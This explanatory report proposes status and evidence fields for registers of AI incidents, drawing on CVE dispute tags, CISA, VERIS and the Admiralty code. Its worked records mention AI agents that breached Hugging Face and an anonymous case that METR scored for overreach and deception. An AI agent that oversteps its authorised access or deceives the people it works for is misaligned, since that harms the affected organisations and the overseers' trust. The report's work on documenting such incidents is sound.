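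The AI Incident Database, a long-running public collection, has the most detailed rules. Atherton and McGregor (2026) write in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. They normally leave out aggregate claims that cannot be broken down into identifiable events, which excludes almost every telemetry figure. A study that reports a pattern can still be included as an "issue", the database's category for hazards.

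The definition of near harm excludes most individual detections too. Something independent of the AI system must have prevented the damage, so a robot that detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down usually doesn't qualify. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm. A vendor that blocked a million malicious prompts therefore couldn't enter them as near harm unless it could document how a particular attack nearly harmed a real target.

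The database's editors use wording to show how strong the evidence is, writing "allegedly" or "reportedly" for an unproven lawsuit and stating a regulator's formal finding directly. This works well for someone reading a single record, but a researcher who wants every confirmed incident can't reliably filter the database by wording. The editors also attach all reports of one event to the same record. This prevents duplicate incidents, but twenty news stories copied from one press release still appear as twenty reports.

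### Status schemes in security and intelligence

Security specialists have long had to manage contested records. The CVE Program authorises organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign a public identifier to each disclosed software flaw. Sometimes the software's maker replies that the program is behaving as intended. NIST's *Understanding Vulnerability Detail Pages* explains that the "disputed" tag is used when one party disagrees with another's assertion that an issue is a vulnerability.

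A disputed record normally stays public. Under the CVE Program's first dispute policy (2022), an objector had to send reasons, and ideally evidence, to the numbering authority. The authority had three business days to acknowledge the objection and normally five more to decide. If it accepted the objection, it changed the record. If the objection was valid but the authority still wouldn't change the record, another body tagged the record as disputed and published the reasons once any appeals were over.

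A new version of the CVE Program's dispute policy took effect in July 2025, according to the *CNA Rules* of VulDB, a vulnerability database that also issues identifiers. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) still require disputes to follow the policy, and recommend that program members who display a record show its tags with the relevant explanations. When an entry is disputed, VulDB adds the objector's reasoning to the public entry.

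The "disputed" tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program podcast *CVE Records States and Tags*, and it seldom leads to rejection of the record. *All American CVE Rejects*, by the security company runZero, counted 31,103 records for 2023, of which 126 were tagged as disputed at the time of the count and 17 had gone from disputed to rejected. About 12% of these 143 disputes ended in rejection, though the total leaves out any that lost the tag without being rejected. Disputes made up less than 0.5% of all records. runZero suggests that the process may be too much trouble, a risk for anyone designing a similar one.

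CISA keeps a list of software flaws that attackers have actually exploited. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw goes on the list only if there is "reliable evidence" that somebody ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, even against a honeypot, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not. The same distinction would suit attacks on agents, because someone who attacks a decoy agent meant to do harm, while someone who publishes a demonstration usually didn't.

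CISA doesn't explain in its guidance what makes evidence reliable. SecurityWeek reports that the agency also uses commercial threat-intelligence services and lists a flaw if it finds their information reliable. An entry can therefore depend on a vendor's private data. Readers have to trust CISA's assessment of that data, which is still better than having only the vendor's.

VERIS is a shared format for recording security incidents. One of its fields marks each incident as confirmed, suspected, near miss or false positive. The "false positive" value is useful because it keeps an investigated false alarm on file, so nobody has to investigate it again. But the field mixes how sure the analyst is with what happened, so a suspected near miss has no value of its own. A separate confidence rating lets an analyst mark an incident as confirmed while doubting some of the details. *Getting Started with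 VERIS* shows that a valid record can be very short, since nearly all the required fields accept "unknown".

Military intelligence analysts have long used the Admiralty code, which grades the source and the information separately. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the information. Analysts use F when they can't judge the source and 6 when they can't judge the information. A usually reliable source with an improbable story gets B5, while an unreliable source whose story others have confirmed gets E1.

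The separation suits vendors' claims. An analyst who gives Check Point a B might rate its statement that detections rose as 2 (probably true) and its inference that attacks rose as 3 (possibly true). But a public register probably shouldn't copy the letters. A company given a D would justifiably object, because it can be reliable about its own logs but not about the rest of the world. Editors can avoid that argument by recording who observed the event and what they could see.

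Analysts can also attach a confidence level to a single statement. In an older incident format from the STIX Project, the entry for an attacker's intended effect has its own description, confidence and source. In *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, which covers more than 200 satellite incidents dating back to 1962, Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues distinguished between what a source had reported, what they had inferred themselves and what was unknown, and they marked each inference "Inferred". When sources disagreed, they recorded the disagreement in their notes and used the most conservative reading that the evidence supported.

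### A short set of fields

A register could combine these ideas in nine fields, most of which need only a few words.

| Field | What the editor enters |
|---|---|
| Claim type | A dated event, or only a claim that such a thing has happened |
| First observer | Who first saw the event, and in what records |
| Affected party's response | Confirmed, denied, declined to comment, not asked, or party unnamed |
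| Public artefacts | Files, code or filings that anyone can examine, and what each one shows |
| Separate origins | The number of parties that observed the event for themselves |
| Status | One value each for the event, the AI involvement and the harm |
| Date last checked | When an editor last looked for new evidence |
| What would change the status | The specific evidence that would raise or lower it |
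| History of corrections | Dated changes, with the old wording kept |

Registers need separate values for "declined to comment" and "not asked", because readers may otherwise take a company's silence as agreement when nobody contacted it. There will often be far fewer separate origins than reports. For example, METR's and Redwood Research's accounts of their joint Hugging Face investigation add no new origin.

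The date last checked helps readers tell a record that has held up on review from one that nobody has revisited. If an editor can't fill in what would change the status, the claim is probably one that nobody could show to be false, and the editor should ask for a more precise one.

The status field has six values, and each has a rule for when to use it.

| Status | Rule |
|---|---|
| Not stated | No source makes the claim |
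| Reported | One origin supports the claim, and nobody outside it has examined the evidence |
| Examined | A named outsider has examined the underlying evidence and found that it supports the claim |
| Corroborated | At least two parties support the claim with evidence they collected separately |
| Disputed | Somebody in a position to know denies the claim and gives reasons, and the available evidence doesn't settle it |
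| Refuted | Evidence contradicts the claim, or the original source has withdrawn it |

If a claim meets the rules for both "examined" and "corroborated", the editor uses "corroborated" and names the outside examiner in a note. "Disputed" and "refuted" override the other values. An objection without reasons doesn't change the status, but it still belongs in the affected party's response.

These values describe who has checked a claim, not how likely it is to be true. The AI Incident Database could therefore adopt them without starting to adjudicate. An editor can establish that two companies kept separate records of a break-in without deciding which company was to blame.

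The editor sets separate statuses for the event, the AI involvement and the harm, because one can change without the others. Suppose a register had listed PromptLock in August 2025 as a criminal attack with AI-powered ransomware. Once its makers came forward, the editor would have changed the status of the event to "refuted". The editor would also have changed the status of the AI involvement to "corroborated", since ESET's analysis and the makers' account both showed that the program used a language model.

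The harm claim should also specify the harm and whether it happened or nearly happened. For example, if a company has confirmed that an intruder copied its files but has published nothing about any financial loss, the register can mark "files copied" as "corroborated" and "financial loss" as "not stated".

### Two completed records

The table applies the fields to the Hugging Face breach and to one of the two incidents that companies shared anonymously with METR.

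| Field | Hugging Face breach | Anonymous incident on METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | Dated event, 11 July 2026 | Such a thing has happened |
| First observer | Hugging Face, in its own systems | An unnamed AI company |
| Affected party's response | Confirmed; it disclosed the breach itself | Party unnamed |
| Public artefacts | JFrog's release notes, which confirm flaws in its software but not the break-in | None known |
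| Separate origins | Two: Hugging Face and OpenAI | One |
| Status of the event | Corroborated | Reported |
| Status of the AI involvement | Examined | Reported |
| Status of the harm | Corroborated: access to internal data and credentials | Not stated |
| Date last checked | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 |
| What would change the status | For the AI involvement, records of the agents from a party other than OpenAI | A statement that METR had read the company's logs, or a named company |
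| History of corrections | 21 July: OpenAI named as the agents' operator. 26 August: METR's finding on the agents' purpose added beside OpenAI's | None known |

The AI involvement in the Hugging Face breach is hard to classify. An editor could argue for "corroborated" because Hugging Face concluded from its own logs that agents were responsible before it knew whose they were. But only OpenAI had direct records of what the agents did. METR's team examined many of those records, which clearly meets the rule for "examined". An editor who is unsure between two values should choose the lower one and explain why in a note.

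OpenAI and METR's team gave different explanations of the attack's purpose, which has no separate status in this record. A register that included purpose would need to treat it as a fourth claim.

The anonymous incident gets low values because little about it is public, but it may be just as real as the breach. If METR saw convincing evidence before it accepted the case, it could raise the status of the event and the AI involvement to "examined" by adding one sentence about what it saw, and the company could stay anonymous. The harm would remain "not stated", because METR's scores cover overreach and deception, and an agent can do both without causing damage.

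The AI Incident Database would probably leave this incident out until somebody described an actual or near harm. METR has good reason to include it because it wants to know how agents behave, including when they deceive without harming anyone. The two registers' totals can differ without either being wrong, so anyone comparing them should compare the definitions first.

### Statistics in a table of their own

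A register can keep Check Point's fivefold rise in a separate table of statistics, with fields that suit a number. The rise has no single date and no affected party to ask, and if it were listed among the incidents, it would count as one no matter how many attacks lay behind it. Leaving it out altogether would lose information that readers will look for anyway, often after seeing the figure in a headline.

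| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as measured | The median rate at which Check Point's products flagged long items as malicious rose about fivefold |
| Publisher and first source | Check Point Research, *AI Security Report 2026* |
| Period | March to May 2026 |
| Denominator | "Everything observed"; number of items and customers not published |
| Detector changes | Lakera released several versions before and during 2026; Check Point didn't identify the version behind each month's rate |
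| Separate origins | One |
| Status of the number | Reported |
| Status of the inference that attacks rose | Reported, as the publisher's inference |
| Linked incident records | None |
| Date last checked | 7 October 2026 |
| What would change the status | A recount by an outside auditor, with one version of the detector applied to both months |
| History of corrections | None known |

The two status rows track the measurement and its interpretation separately. An auditor could raise the number's status to "examined" in a few days without showing that attackers had become more active.

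The row for linked incidents is empty because Check Point named no individual events behind the rise. Each of the ten verified cases of indirect injection in the same report could have its own record in the table of events. If Check Point later described one attack from its telemetry, with a date and a target, an editor could create a record for it and link it in this row.

A statistics table would also have helped with survey figures such as Gravitee's 88%, which one website credited to Cisco. An editor who had recorded the survey's sponsor, question and sample could have shown whose figure it was with a link. The register should never add statistics to its count of events, even when a vendor calls each detection an incident.

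### Whether strict rules hide real events

Strict rules can hide real events, and the losses may be large. Suppose that a register receives 100 reports, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. A second origin exists for 30% of the true ones, and a mistaken second report exists for 5% of the false ones. If the editors publish only reports with a second origin, they publish

0.30 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 25

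records. Of these, 24 are true, which looks excellent. But the editors have left out 56 real events, more than twice as many as they published.

The strict list would also omit some kinds of events more than others. Large companies with good logs can produce a second origin more easily than small firms can. The list would lose incidents whose victims want to stay anonymous, and most attacks that only one vendor could observe. A researcher who used it might conclude that agents mostly cause trouble at large technology companies.

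A register can solve this by using the status to label records rather than exclude them. In the example, the register would publish all 100 reports and label 25 as "corroborated" and 75 as "reported". An engineer looking for ideas about what might go wrong could then read all 100, while somebody writing a legal brief might use only the 25 corroborated ones.

Readers may still take "reported" to mean "false". That would be a bad mistake in the example, where 56 of the 75 reported events (about 75%) are real. A short explanation next to the label would help, and so would a regular check. The editors could thoroughly investigate 30 records that have been labelled "reported" for a year and publish how many turned out to be real.

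Some submissions, such as a screenshot with no known origin, will be too weak even for "reported". Enkrypt AI's quarantine is a reasonable place for these, and the company promises that failed submissions are "not quietly dropped". Publishing the number of quarantined leads each month would also help. If accepted incidents stayed flat while quarantined leads tripled, readers would know that the acceptance rules might be keeping a real rise in incidents out of the count.

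Verification takes time, so a chart of corroborated incidents will nearly always dip in the most recent months. Editors can correct for this by using the dates in the history of corrections to compare incidents at the same age, for example by counting how many had reached "corroborated" 90 days after their first report. Even then, a rise might only mean that companies had become more willing to confirm incidents.

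### What grading costs editors

Most registers have few editors and a lot of material. The AI Incident Database had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. If an editor spent ten minutes grading each of them, the work would take

6,173 × 10 / 60 ≈ 1,029 hours,

or about 26 working weeks. This overstates the cost, because editors would grade events, and many events have several reports. But it leaves out the time needed to recheck old records, which never ends.

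Most of this work can wait. Under an existing database rule, editors who change an old record for an unrelated reason don't have to research the AI systems involved, unless the evidence is already clear. The same rule could apply to verification, so that old records show "not yet graded" until somebody needs them.

For a new record, an editor who has read the source already knows who reported the event and can enter "reported" in a few seconds. A higher status takes longer, but the people who want it can do much of the work. A vendor that wants its account of an attack marked "examined" can name the outsider who read its logs and ask that person to confirm it. The editor then has to check that person's statement rather than investigate the attack.

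Editors can decide how often to recheck a record by how much it is used. A record that lawmakers and journalists cite every week is worth rechecking every few months, while one that nobody opens can wait until a new report arrives. Editors should probably recheck "disputed" records more often than the rest, because they are the most likely to mislead readers between checks.

Software can help with the routine parts. Enkrypt AI classifies records with a rule engine, and a curator reviews the results and records a reason for every change. A language model could suggest duplicates, extract dates and draft the first five fields. A person should still approve any move above "reported", because the number of separate origins depends on who copied from whom, and articles often omit this.

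Editors will sometimes disagree about how to grade a record, so a register should test its rules before applying them widely. Two editors could independently grade the same 50 records. If they agreed on the event in 47 cases but on the AI involvement in only 30, the rule for AI involvement would need rewriting. If they kept confusing "examined" with "corroborated", the register could merge the two grades and lose fairly little detail.

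A register with one part-time editor could start by recording only the first observer, the number of separate origins and the three statuses. For most new records, these fields would contain a name, the number one, and "reported" or "not stated" for each claim.
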